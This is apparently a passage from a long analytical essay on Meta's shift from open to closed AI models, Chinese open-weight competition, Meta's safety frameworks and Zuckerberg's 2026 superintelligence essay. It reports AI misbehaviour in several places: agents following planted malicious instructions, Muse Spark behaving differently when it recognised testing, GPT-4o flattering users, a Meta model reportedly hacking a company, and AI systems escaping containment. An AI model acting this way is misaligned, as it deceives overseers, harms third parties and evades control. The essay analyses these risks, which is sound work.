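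Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, in April 2025. Its announcement advertised a high score on LMArena, a site that shows people two anonymous answers to the same question and ranks models by which answers people prefer. Meta had submitted an "experimental" version of Maverick, tuned for conversation, that nobody could download. It ranked second. LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and it changed its rules. When LMArena tested the version of Maverick that Meta had released, it ranked 32nd.

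Meta had mentioned the tuning in its announcement, and it denied a separate rumour that it had trained the models on test questions. But a developer choosing a model from the ranking would have downloaded something noticeably different from the model people had voted for. In January 2026, after leaving Meta, LeCun told the Financial Times that the results had been "fudged a little bit".

Llama 4 would not have led even with better presentation. Artificial Analysis (2026) gives Llama 4 Maverick 18 points and Llama 4 Scout 13 on its Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, compared with 52 for the closed Muse Spark a year later. Neither Llama 4 model was a reasoning model, which put both at a disadvantage on difficult problems. Meta released no new model in the year between them and Muse Spark, so Llama did not become the most advanced family in 2025 or later.

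By July 2025, the top four open models on LMArena were all Chinese. Silicon UK's *China AI Models Top Open-Source Rankings* lists them as Moonshot's Kimi K2, DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and MiniMax's M1. Closed models from Google, OpenAI and xAI still ranked above all four.

OpenAI released gpt-oss the following month. Artificial Analysis, quoted in Willison (2025), called the larger version the most intelligent American open model but ranked it behind R1, which scored 59 points, and a Qwen model, which scored 64. OpenAI's model was much smaller than either and could run on a single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, so it might have been the best choice for a hospital that owned just one. Google, Microsoft, IBM and Nvidia (with its Nemotron family) also released open models in 2025, but Understanding AI judged that none of them matched the best Chinese models.

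Artificial Analysis occasionally changes the tests in its index, so scores from different months are not directly comparable. The order of open models has been more stable. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave 54 points each to Kimi K2.6 and a model from Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and cars, and 52 to DeepSeek V4 Pro. In September, Xiaomi claimed 46.3 points for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro on a revised index, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). That compared with 45 for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and 44 for Kimi K3.

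Muse Spark Open, released in October, scored 39 points on the index by Meta's own figures. AFP's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026) reported Meta's claim that the model rivalled and sometimes outperformed leading Chinese models. That may be true of particular tasks, but on that score the model was about seven points short of leading the index. Meta's narrower claim, that this was the most capable American open model to date, could be true even if Chinese models were better.

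Later that month, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked fourth among all models. Moonshot had released the model's weights by 27 November, according to the People's Daily article *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), and Kimi K3.1 Pro then led the open models with 47 points.

Amazon entered the contest in December with Ergo, an open-weight model with 1.1 trillion weights. According to Khaleej Times' *Amazon joins frontier AI race* (2026), Ron Diamant, a vice president in Amazon's chip division, said no American company with Amazon's reputation was providing an open-weight model, so Amazon had "decided to plug that hole". The remark was partly a sales pitch, since Meta had released Muse Spark Open less than two months earlier.

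### Downloads, tokens and money

Qwen had become the world's most downloaded model family by late 2025, according to an analysis of Hugging Face data by the ATOM Project, which campaigns for American open models. Researcher Nathan Lambert told a conference that Qwen alone was "roughly matching the entire American open model ecosystem". In July 2026, *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models*, an article from the Chinese state outlet Guangming Online, reported a Hugging Face figure that Chinese models accounted for 41% of the platform's downloads over the previous year, more than any other country's.

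These download counts are a poor guide to how much people use each model. A server that downloads a model every time it restarts can add hundreds to the count, while a hosting company may download a model once and use it to serve a million people. Small models also get more downloads because more computers can run them. The counts exclude closed models, so Qwen could rank first even if most businesses used Claude or ChatGPT.

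OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests to whichever model a customer selects, gives a better measure of use by counting tokens. In August 2026, 60% of the token requests it received from the United States went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, according to the congressional report. In the week to 3 December, Chinese laboratories accounted for 73% of OpenRouter's tokens worldwide and American ones for 19%, according to tracker figures cited in UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*. The 73% may include some closed models, since Alibaba does not release the weights of its largest ones.

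OpenRouter's customers are probably more willing than most to change models, because the service sells easy switching. Its data leave out large firms with their own OpenAI contracts and companies that run Qwen on their own machines. The congressional report warned that spending figures might "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models because they miss companies that run the models themselves.

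Tokens also say little about money. Suppose that American models cost r times as much per token, on average, as Chinese ones. With the December shares, the two groups would earn the same when

19 × r = 73, or r ≈ 3.8.

If the price difference were larger, American laboratories would take more of the revenue. The congressional report found that American models could cost up to 30 times as much. If that were the average difference, American laboratories would collect nearly 90% of what customers spent on the two groups. Cheap tokens can also inflate usage totals. By OpenRouter's own figures, paid tokens rose 44-fold between early January and mid-November 2026, but spending rose only 7.6-fold.

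Ordinary people still mostly use American AI. UA.News reports that the Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, found that American models received more than 90% of the traffic to American and Chinese AI websites in August 2025 and accounted for 81% of app downloads in the third quarter of 2026. This matters for Clegg's hope that an American standard would spread American values, because the AI most people use is already American, and much of it is closed.

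### How far the open models trail

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models were about four months behind closed ones. Mozilla reported a similar figure in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

The gap may have widened since then. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* suggests it could reach nine months. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis's index with 65 points, 18 more than Kimi K3.1 Pro. In April, the best open models were six points behind the leader, though on an older set of tests that may have suited them better.

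Tom's Hardware gives two reasons to expect the gap to grow. First, the US government has tightened rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia, and Reuters reported that Z.ai had postponed releases because it had fewer chips. Second, American laboratories have made distillation harder. Tom's Hardware also cites Epoch AI's estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap, which covered only cyber skills.

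An open model can become popular despite a nine-month lag if it is cheap enough. PYMNTS's *Amazon Enters the Open Model Race With Ergo* puts Ergo at a tenth of the price of the closed models it trails. For a task like summarising a contract, that is a good deal if the summary is just as accurate.

### Was Clegg right about China?

Clegg had warned that an open standard would emerge with or without the United States, and he was partly right. Capable open models spread quickly without American leadership. A US law against releasing weights would not have stopped DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot, and it would probably have left American companies with even fewer alternatives to Chinese models.

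Clegg warned the US government against restricting open models, and it never restricted them, so Meta remained free to release its own. American open models fell behind because Llama 4 was weak and because the companies with the best American models chose not to publish them. By 2026, Meta was also keeping its best models closed. Someone who accepted Clegg's argument could therefore criticise Meta more easily than the government.

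The prediction that there would be a single standard has held up less well. Since July 2025, Moonshot, Alibaba and Xiaomi have each had the highest-ranked open model, and Moonshot has regained first place. Developers could follow the ranking because switching models was easy. Llama's history is the best evidence that developers don't stay with a model just because it is popular. Unlike Linux on the world's servers, Llama lost its position quickly. It was the best-known open model family in 2024, with hundreds of millions of downloads, and Qwen overtook it in about a year.

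Easy switching also makes China's position less secure. If an American company released a better model at the same price, many of Moonshot's users could move to it within weeks. Chinese leadership is therefore less alarming than Clegg's comparison with Android implies, but the United States would also gain less by taking the lead. A country would have to keep producing the best open model to hold the influence that Clegg expected a standard to bring.

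Opinions differ on how worried Washington should be. In *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Williams (2026) argued that America had bet on frontier models and could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Uren similarly thinks the main danger is that American laboratories cannot compete with Chinese models that are good enough and far cheaper. Zilan Qian of GovAI, a research organisation, is more sceptical. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian points out that Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones in tests, and that many claims that China is winning mistake "examples as the whole landscape". Anysphere's use of Kimi, for example, shows that a serious American company found a Chinese model worth building on, but not how many others did.

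A more lasting dependence could develop on the hardware that runs the models. Software written for CUDA, the programming system for Nvidia's chips, can't simply run on another maker's chips. According to Tom's Hardware, DeepSeek is moving its software from CUDA to Huawei's open-source system for its Ascend chips. If popular Chinese models came to run best on Huawei's chips, companies and governments might buy those chips to use the models, and their data centres would be much harder to replace than a model.

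American companies have the same incentive to release free models, which can help them sell other products. Amazon runs Ergo on its own Trainium chips, and Nvidia, which plans to expand the Nemotron family, sells the hardware that most models need. Wei Sun, an analyst at the research company Counterpoint, said open models might increase use of a company's cloud services and hardware, but that lasting revenue from the models was still uncertain.

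### The AI Action Plan

The White House adopted much of Meta's argument on 23 July 2025, exactly a year after Zuckerberg's letter. Its AI Action Plan called for "leading open models founded on American values", arguing that open models had geostrategic value because they could become global standards in academic research and some areas of business. The plan left developers to decide whether to release their models, and proposed to help mainly by making computing power easier for start-ups and universities to obtain.

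The plan was more cautious than Clegg's post. It expected open models to become standards only in some areas, and it did not say that the best American model had to be open. Cheaper computing could help a university train a modest model, but the plan gave Meta, Google or OpenAI little reason to release their best models. Sixteen months later, the congressional report still urged the government to build up an American open-weight ecosystem. Uren thought this was one of the report's best ideas, and better than merely obstructing China's ecosystem.

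### Do values and security risks travel with the weights?

The Action Plan also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to check Chinese models for censorship and government propaganda. In September 2025, the center reported that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models it tested. An open model can therefore reflect the politics of the country it comes from, at least until someone modifies it.

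But a Chinese model's answers can be fairly easy to change. In February 2025, Perplexity, an American search company, fine-tuned R1 to answer questions about subjects that China censors and released the result as R1 1776. A company that builds a news assistant on a Chinese model has good reason to do the same. Anysphere has less reason, because programmers seldom ask its coding tool, Cursor, about those subjects. China's influence on the models is therefore likely to last longest where users never test for it or don't care.

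Security faults are more worrying because they may not be visible in ordinary use. The centre found that software agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents using American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. That could reflect weaker safety training, which a company in any country might neglect. A fault that the security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 was more closely tied to politics. R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with serious vulnerabilities when the request mentioned a topic that is politically sensitive in China, such as Tibet. CrowdStrike suspected that this was an accidental side effect of R1's political training rather than a deliberate trap.

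These results concern particular models from 2025 and don't show that every product built on one has the same faults. The congressional report hasn't established a wider danger either. It said risks were growing as Chinese models improved but that ordinary security tests might not detect them, a claim Uren called "a bit handwavy". He notes that any AI system may have risks that are hard to detect, so companies should take precautions wherever they get their models. DoorDash told the investigators that it treated a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, and checked that nobody had tampered with the files.

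Customers may avoid a model because it is Chinese, even if it has no proven fault. Understanding AI spoke to several people whose organisations could not use Chinese models for branding or compliance reasons. Those organisations may well choose an American model that scores a few points lower, which gives Meta, Amazon and Nvidia a market where they don't have to beat Moonshot.

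## Why did Meta stop releasing its best models?

For a year after Llama 4, Meta had no new open model to offer companies that avoided Chinese ones. It released its next model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 but did not release the weights. Meta had first set written limits on open release in February 2025, two months before Llama 4.

### The Frontier AI Framework

Around the time of the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul, Meta and other companies promised to define which risks they would consider intolerable. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) does this for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons, describing scenarios in each area that could lead to a catastrophe. In one, a model breaks into a fully patched company network from start to finish, far more cheaply than criminals could buy the same service. In another, a small group with little skill reliably carries out complex biological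 laboratory work.

Meta assigns its most advanced models to one of three levels:

1. Moderate: the model would not help significantly with any of the scenarios. Meta can release it.
2. High: the model would help significantly, but not enough to carry out a scenario. Meta restricts it to a core research team and does not release it unless safeguards reduce the risk to moderate.
3. Critical: the model would make possible a scenario that would not happen without it, and Meta cannot reduce the risk. Meta stops developing it.

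The risk level depends partly on how Meta plans to release the model. Meta counts fine-tuning and misuse filters among the safeguards that can lower the risk, but anyone with a downloaded copy could undo the fine-tuning and run the model without the filters. The same model might therefore be a moderate risk inside Meta's products and a high risk as a download. Under these rules, Meta could let the public use such a model but would have to keep its weights private.

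Outsiders can't easily check Meta's ratings. Meta wrote that evaluation methods were not yet good enough to support numerical limits, so senior managers make the final judgement. Meta defines an uplift study, which measures how much a model helps, as a comparison between people who have the model and people who have only existing resources, including existing AI models. The baseline therefore rises as other companies release stronger models.

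In *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, the Center for AI Policy found it refreshing, after Meta's publicity for open models, that the company admitted some models may be too dangerous to release. But it objected that the framework covered only misuse and not what AI agents might do by themselves. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, described the framework's bar for cyberattacks as very high. Models seem closer to reaching that bar since AISI's tests of two OpenAI models in December 2026.

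In February 2025, Meta wrote that it still intended to release models openly, and in an accompanying post, quoted in TechRadar's *Meta reveals what kinds of AI even it would think too risky*, it called open-sourcing AI "not optional". The three levels concern only danger, so a harmless but commercially valuable model would be rated moderate, and the levels would not stop Meta from publishing it.

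### Behemoth and the new laboratory

When Llama 4 disappointed developers in April 2025, Meta had announced but not released Behemoth, the largest model in the family. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, describes the reorganisation that followed. In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as Meta's first chief AI officer. Wang took charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), and he and Zuckerberg reportedly offered some researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

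On 14 July, the New York Times reported that Wang and a few other senior members of MSL had discussed abandoning Behemoth and developing a closed model instead. Its sources were two people with knowledge of the matter, according to OODA Loop's *Meta’s New Superintelligence Lab Is Discussing Major A.I. Strategy Changes*. The talks were preliminary and any change needed Zuckerberg's approval, but the teams working on Behemoth had already stopped running new tests on it, according to Slashdot's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab Considers Shift To Closed AI Model* (2025). Analytics India Magazine attributed the model's delay to poor internal performance. Meta said its position on open source was "unchanged" but did not say whether it would release Behemoth, according to AI News.

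The two decisions in the report did not have to go together, since Meta could have dropped a disappointing model and still published its replacement. If Behemoth performed badly, Meta is also unlikely to have dropped it because it was dangerous.

### What Zuckerberg said on 30 July 2025

Two weeks later, Zuckerberg published a letter, *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that Meta had begun to see its AI systems slowly improve themselves and that superintelligence was "now in sight". He said Meta would bring everyone a "personal superintelligence" to help them pursue their own goals. He wanted to share the benefits as broadly as possible, but warned that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

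Zuckerberg did not say what those concerns were or which kinds of model they might affect. He also described sharing differently than in 2024, when he wanted people to have the weights so that they could build their own systems. In the letter, he promised to deliver new technology to billions of people through Meta's products, including glasses that would see what their owners saw and hear what they heard. Meta could do this without publishing any weights. In Seger and colleagues' terms, he was still offering to democratise the use of AI, but no longer clearly its development.

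That afternoon, an analyst from JPMorgan asked him whether his thinking on open source had changed as Meta pursued superintelligence and higher returns on its investments. The transcript of Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025) has the fullest explanation he gave that year. He said that his thinking had not "particularly changed" and that Meta had always published some of its models and kept others. He then described two trends:

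1. Some models were becoming too big for many other people to use. Meta had to ask whether sharing them was useful or was "primarily helping competitors or something like that".
2. As Meta approached real superintelligence, there would be a different set of safety concerns, which he said he had written about in that morning's letter.

He expected Meta to continue producing and sharing leading open models, and to continue keeping some models to itself.

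Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. SiliconANGLE's *Zuckerberg outlines Meta’s vision for AI superintelligence* (2025) concluded that Zuckerberg would keep superintelligence proprietary, which goes further than his letter did. An opinion column in Advisor Perspectives (2025) called the new direction "a critical pivot" away from open-source AI. Zuckerberg had not committed to making the next model either open or closed.

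### A closed Muse Spark

LeCun, who had made the fullest case for open models and was Meta's best-known scientific advocate of them, had left the company by January 2026. His departure can't explain why MSL's leaders were discussing a closed model in July 2025, when he was still there. By then, Zuckerberg had appointed another researcher, Shengjia Zhao, as MSL's chief scientist.

In December 2025, Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* reported that Meta was working on a model codenamed Avocado. People familiar with the plans said Meta might launch it in the spring as a closed model and sell access to it.

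On 6 April 2026, two days before Muse Spark launched, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Meta planned to offer open versions of its new models eventually, but would keep some of the largest models closed. First, it wanted to keep some pieces proprietary and make sure that the open versions did not add new levels of safety risk. The same sources said that Wang wanted developers to have an American open model, and that he saw Meta as serving consumers while OpenAI and Anthropic focused on governments and businesses. Meta argued that it reached more people than its rivals anyway, by putting AI into WhatsApp, Facebook and Instagram for free.

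Muse Spark appeared in Meta's assistant on 8 April. Other companies could use it only if Meta selected them for a private API preview. As Kahn pointed out, this made it more proprietary than the closed models that rivals sold to anyone. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) described the model's abilities and safety tests at length but gave no reason for withholding the weights. Zuckerberg wrote on Threads that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

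Meta never published a full explanation for the closed launch. The available evidence consists of Zuckerberg's remarks from nine months earlier, accounts from unnamed sources, and Meta's safety documents. People have used it to support four explanations: that the models had become too dangerous to publish, that Meta had fallen behind, that it wanted to earn money from its models, and that open releases helped its rivals.

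### Had the models become too dangerous?

If safety was the reason, Meta should have changed course when its tests found a dangerous ability, or at least when it had good reason to expect one. It should have withheld only the models that are dangerous without safeguards, regardless of their commercial value.

The best evidence for this explanation is the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, which Meta published on 28 April 2026. By then, Meta had replaced its 2025 framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which added loss of control of an AI system to the risks covered. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) says the new rules apply to open models, models behind an API and closed models. Meta judged Muse Spark without safeguards to be high risk for chemical and biological harm, because the tests could not rule out that it would contribute materially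 to one of the threat scenarios.

Meta then added safeguards until it considered the remaining risk moderate or lower. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, and the finished system refused 98% of the biological questions in one test. Meta also set up systems to detect people who kept trying to misuse the model and watch for suspicious behaviour over longer periods. It can monitor people this way only when they use its servers, so it could offer Muse Spark in its own products but could not safely publish the model in the same form.

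Some of Meta's test results could also be used to argue for publishing Muse Spark. Meta compared it with three unnamed open models on the hardest steps in making a weapon. The strongest of the three scored lower than Muse Spark on chemical threats (53.3 to 66.7) but higher on biological threats (56.3 to 50.0), and both scored 92.0 on carrying out an operation. If people could already download a model that was about as helpful, publishing Muse Spark might have added fairly little to the risk, at least in biology. Muse Spark's hacking skills were also well below the frontier. It solved 65.4% of CyBench, a set of hacking puzzles, at the first attempt, compared with 93.0% for Claude Opus 4.6.

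Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, found that Muse Spark recognised when it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had examined. Meta found signs that this affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous abilities. A developer that isn't sure its tests reflect how a model will behave in ordinary use has good reason not to release the weights, because it can't withdraw them afterwards. Meta did not, however, present the result as a reason for keeping Muse Spark's weights.

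The timing does not fit the safety explanation well. Meta wrote in April 2026 that it had spent the last nine months rebuilding its training methods, so the work began in about July 2025, when MSL's leaders discussed making the next model closed. They did not yet have Muse Spark to test, and their most powerful model was the disappointing Behemoth. They may have expected a later model to be dangerous, as Zuckerberg's letter implied, but Muse Spark's test results cannot have prompted the discussion.

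The results could still be why Meta kept the weights closed in April 2026. According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), the next version also reached the high-risk level before Meta added safeguards. Three months later, Meta published Muse Spark Open. Either Meta had made that model safer than its predecessors, or it now thought that publishing it would add little to what people could do with other open models.

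### Falling behind after Llama 4

Meta's weakened technical position explains the timing much better. Llama 4 came out in April 2025, Wang arrived in June, and by early July his team was discussing whether to give up on Behemoth. Oman Observer's *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model* reports that Meta fell behind Anthropic and OpenAI and then began to develop a closed model.

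This explains why Meta released nothing for a year. Releasing Behemoth would probably have embarrassed the company again, and the new team had to build a replacement almost from scratch. But that doesn't explain why Meta closed the replacement. A company that is behind has less to lose by publishing its models, and can use them to win developers who would otherwise ignore it. Meta had done this with Llama 2, and DeepSeek and Alibaba had done it since.

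If weak models had been the only reason, Meta should have resumed publishing its best models once they were good enough. In August 2026, Zuckerberg said Meta would resume releasing some open models now that MSL was up and running, according to Axios, which supports the idea that the gap was partly a period of rebuilding. But in October Meta kept Muse Wonder closed, although it was the company's most capable model so far and the one most likely to restore its reputation among developers.

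Falling behind may have influenced the decision indirectly. It led Zuckerberg to spend billions of dollars on a new team, and he would naturally have asked what Meta was getting for the money. Giving a model away is harder after an investment that large, even if Meta was happy to give away earlier models that cost less.

### Models that customers pay for

If Meta closed its models to make money from them, we would expect it to have done so when it began planning to sell access, and to have kept the models customers would pay most for while publishing less valuable ones. The December 2025 Bloomberg article directly supports this explanation, since the people it quotes connected the closed release with selling access. Meta then opened a private preview of the API in April and introduced paid access in July.

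Meta was not, however, closing its models to raise money quickly. In July 2025, its finance chief, Susan Li, told investors that she did not expect generative AI to bring in meaningful revenue that year or the next. Zuckerberg also thought Meta would earn a much higher return by using its computers to serve its own customers than by renting them to other companies. When Muse Spark launched, Meta was not yet selling access to it, and most people could use it only through the free assistant.

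That is weak evidence against a longer-term commercial motive. On the same call, Zuckerberg said that Meta usually spends several years getting a new product to billions of people before it tries to make much money from it. A closed model can help a company do that even if it never sells API access. If Meta's assistant is noticeably better than its competitors', people have a reason to use it, but publishing the weights would let anyone build an assistant on the same model. Meta would have had this kind of motive in July 2025, and it would apply most strongly to Meta's best model.

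The commercial explanation also fits what Meta did in October 2026, when it offered Muse Wonder through its API and published the weaker Muse Spark Open. A rule based purely on safety could have led to the same choice, because more capable models are usually more dangerous. Distinguishing the two explanations would require seeing what Meta did with a model that was valuable but harmless, or one that was dangerous but hard to sell.

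### Rivals who build on Meta's work

The evidence that Meta worried about helping its rivals is brief but comes directly from Zuckerberg, who linked this worry to model size on the July 2025 call. As a model grows, fewer people can run it on their own machines, and more of the direct benefit goes to companies with large data centres, some of which compete with Meta. Size alone is not a reason to withhold a model, since outsiders can still distil a large model or use it through hosting companies.

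Zuckerberg had been much less worried a year earlier. In 2024, he wrote that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue, sustainability, or ability to invest in research" (quoted in Nolan, 2025). He reasoned that Meta did not depend on selling access to models. In January 2025, DeepSeek showed what rivals could do with Meta's work by building some of its smaller models on Llama. This may have changed Zuckerberg's mind, since the timing roughly fits, but he did not mention DeepSeek when he explained his position.

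This explanation predicts that Meta would withhold its largest models and publish the smaller ones. But Kahn quotes Meta describing Muse Spark, the first model it withheld, as "small and fast by design", so the argument that outsiders would find the model too big to use hardly applied.

But even a small model can reveal valuable methods. Meta claimed that its new training process could match Llama 4 Maverick's ability with less than a tenth of the computing power. The weights would not have revealed the whole process, but competitors could have learned something from the model's design and trained their own models on an unlimited number of its answers. Axios reported that Meta planned to keep some pieces proprietary before publishing open versions, which suggests that Meta was considering this risk.

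Meta's worry about rivals and its wish to earn money are hard to separate, because a company that earned nothing from its models, directly or indirectly, would have little reason to mind if competitors used them. Together, these motives explain Meta's choice of a closed model better than either safety or falling behind does. The failure of Llama 4 probably explains why Meta made that choice in the summer of 2025. By April 2026, Meta's safety tests had given it another reason not to publish Muse Spark as it stood, and that reason might have been enough without the commercial ones.

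### Had Meta changed its policy?

Zuckerberg's claim that his thinking had not changed is more reasonable than some headlines suggested. The two concerns he described in July 2025 closely match the conditions he gave Patel in April 2024, one about a change in what models could do and the other about whether a release helped Meta. Nolan noticed the first condition at the time and wrote that Zuckerberg had left himself "some wiggle room".

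Meta's framework of February 2025 turned the first condition into a procedure five months before the letter, while the company was still preparing to publish Llama 4. The framework made Patel's objection about reversible fine-tuning a practical reason for Meta to treat a downloadable model differently from one on its own servers. By the time Muse Spark was ready, Meta's rules allowed it to withhold such a model's weights without breaking any earlier promise about safety.

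But Meta had also encouraged developers to expect more than the conditions guaranteed. In July 2024, Zuckerberg said openness would last over many generations of models, and he left the commercial condition out of his letter. Until 2026, Meta had published the weights of each main generation of its language models. When Zuckerberg said in 2025 that Meta had never published everything, he was right about the company's work as a whole, but he left out that the models developers cared about most had been open.

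The two conditions also differ in how much discretion they give Meta. Outsiders can argue about whether a model's abilities have changed in kind, and Meta now publishes test results that help them do so. But only Meta can judge whether a release is still "helping us." A developer who heard the interview with Patel would have known that Meta might one day stop releasing models openly, but could not have used that condition to predict when, or for which models.

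## What does Meta argue and release now?

Meta published Zuckerberg's essay *The Future is for Everyone* on 10 August 2026, the day it released its first open-weight Muse model. The essay is about 6,500 words long and was part of a publicity campaign that included interviews and an opinion piece in the Wall Street Journal, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026). Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 about who should have the weights of language models, but the new essay is about who should direct superintelligence. Much of its argument would apply equally well to an assistant that runs only on Meta's servers.

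### Why Zuckerberg opposes a single superintelligence

AI researchers use the word "alignment" for the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people intend. Zuckerberg thinks it is a mistake to expect that a laboratory, given enough time, could align one superintelligence so well that it would be good for everybody. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have different values, and some of their interests conflict.
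2. A single superintelligence would have to put some of those values ahead of others.
3. It therefore could not be benevolent to everyone.
4. People and institutions with competing interests keep one another in check, as they do in democracies and markets.
5. So the safest future is one in which many superintelligent systems compete and individuals direct most of them.

Any superintelligence would have to rank some values above others, but every institution does this. A country has one constitution, and people of different religions can live under it because it leaves most religious decisions to them. A single superintelligence could in principle do the same. A better reason for Zuckerberg to fear it is that nobody could correct it or remove the people who controlled it, which would be dangerous even if everyone had the same values.

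A separate question is whether a developer can reliably give an AI system anyone's values. Zuckerberg argues that people will not trust an agent with sensitive tasks unless it serves their goals, so if billions of people come to use and scrutinise such agents, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests".

This argument is too quick, because people trust a product that has worked well in the situations they have met so far. An assistant that flatters its users, as GPT-4o did after its April 2025 update, may even become more popular because of it. An agent could also run a million ordinary errands well and then behave badly the first time someone puts it in charge of something important.

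Anthony Aguirre, head of the AI safety non-profit Future of Life Institute, doubted that anyone could control such systems. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, report that a Meta model hacked another company days before the essay appeared, and that AI models had hacked other companies at least three times recently. Aguirre asked what made Meta think it could control something far smarter, and called on governments to arrange a pause in advanced AI development.

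If nobody told the Meta model to attack that company, the incident is evidence against the assumption that agents will stick to their users' goals. It doesn't show that one superintelligence would be safer than many, because a single system that ignored its instructions would have no rival to stop it.

Zuckerberg expects competing agents to restrain one another, which works only if their faults differ. If five independent systems each miss a certain kind of harmful plan one time in ten, all five will miss it only once in 100,000 times (0.1⁵ = 0.00001). Five copies of the same model might all miss it one time in ten, and they might also cooperate. Axios noted that the essay appeared while AI systems were breaking out of the closed environments meant to contain them and "comparing notes on message boards".

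Zuckerberg accepts part of this point, writing that several laboratories with models that had different values would improve the balance. But Meta itself hopes to supply agents to billions of people. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, told Chan and Ortutay that Zuckerberg was right about the importance of open-source AI, but that only Meta would benefit if everyone used systems it had designed. Lane was talking about competition, but if the world relied on one company's agents, many agents would also have the same faults.

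### When AI improves itself

The essay discusses one way the balance could fail. AI systems may become able to do the research that produces better AI systems (recursive self-improvement). Zuckerberg thinks any lab that doesn't allow this will fall behind. But he also thinks a self-improving system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity, and so become more powerful than everyone else combined.

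He hopes several laboratories will reach this stage at about the same time. He also wants Meta and other companies to build enough computing power to devote some of it to self-improvement and still leave people in charge of the "significant majority" of it.

By his own figure, a majority of the computing power would not be enough. Let s be the share of the world's AI computing power that the self-improving system uses, and k the number of times more efficient it is than the systems people direct. Its share of the total intelligence is then

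sk / (sk + 1 − s).

If the system uses 10% of the computing power and is 100 times as efficient, its share is 10/10.9, or about 92%. With only 1% of the computing power, it would still have about half. People would keep their advantage only if laboratories quickly added the improvements to the models that people use. A company might do so because customers want better models, but it might also keep them to itself to stay ahead of rivals. Zuckerberg doesn't explain how his plan would deal with this.

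### From the courtroom to the computer network

Zuckerberg defends wide access with a thought experiment about a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had such a lawyer, that person could win cases they deserved to lose. If everyone had one, he argues, the courts would be fairer and more efficient than they are today, when one side can often afford much better representation.

He applies the same reasoning to computer security. A person with the only superintelligent AI hacker could break into almost any system. If everyone had one, he thinks all systems would become more secure than they are today, because the AI would "harden and update every system".

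This argument suits a court unusually well, because a lawsuit has known parties, each side gets time to answer the other, and a judge decides the result. Giving the weaker side a better lawyer directly reduces the stronger side's advantage. In a cyberattack, the attacker chooses the target and the moment, and the victim may not learn about the attack for months. The victim's AI can help only if somebody has given it access to the vulnerable machine and permission to change the software. Zuckerberg assumes the AI will update every system, but as the example of the 10,000 organisations showed, even very diligent defenders are likely to leave a few vulnerable.

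He expects the comparison to hold eventually because he thinks superintelligence will make most of the world's code "verifiably secure". Engineers can already prove mathematically that some programs do what their specifications require, and such a proof can rule out attacks that nobody has thought of. If AI made these proofs easy to produce, defenders would gain a lasting advantage. But employees could still give their passwords to impostors, and attackers would have the same models while defenders were securing their code.

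The lawyers may not be equal either. Elsewhere in the essay, Zuckerberg argues that police forces and armies can contain criminals because they have more computing power and can get "significantly more intelligence from the same models". By the same reasoning, a corporation with a thousand times its opponent's budget would get much more from the same superintelligent lawyer.

Meta plans to offer free versions of its agents and to auction additional computing to people who want to pay for it. An auction gives scarce capacity to the highest bidders, so in a legal dispute the richer side could usually buy more preparation from its AI lawyer. That would probably matter in a patent case worth billions, but it might not in a dispute over a rental deposit if the free version could already find every relevant argument.

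Both thought experiments compare a world in which one person has the technology with a world in which everyone does. Many arrangements fall between these, such as several companies selling access to competing models, or defenders getting each new model before the public. Zuckerberg himself supports giving defenders a head start. He proposes that laboratories give the government checkpoints, copies of a model saved partway through training, and provide engineers to help the government find and fix weaknesses in critical systems. This is much closer to AISI's idea of preparation time than to everyone getting the same hacker at once.

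He also cites Hugging Face as a company that used open models "to patch vulnerabilities". But its staff described analysing an attack afterwards, which is weaker support for the claim that wide access makes systems harder to break into.

The essay is more tentative about biological and chemical weapons. Zuckerberg writes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely caused serious problems with them. He thinks developers should adjust their strategy if harmful cases begin to appear. By then it would be too late to change a model whose weights were already published. He also proposes tighter control of dangerous physical materials and faster approval of new treatments.

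### What the essay asks of Washington

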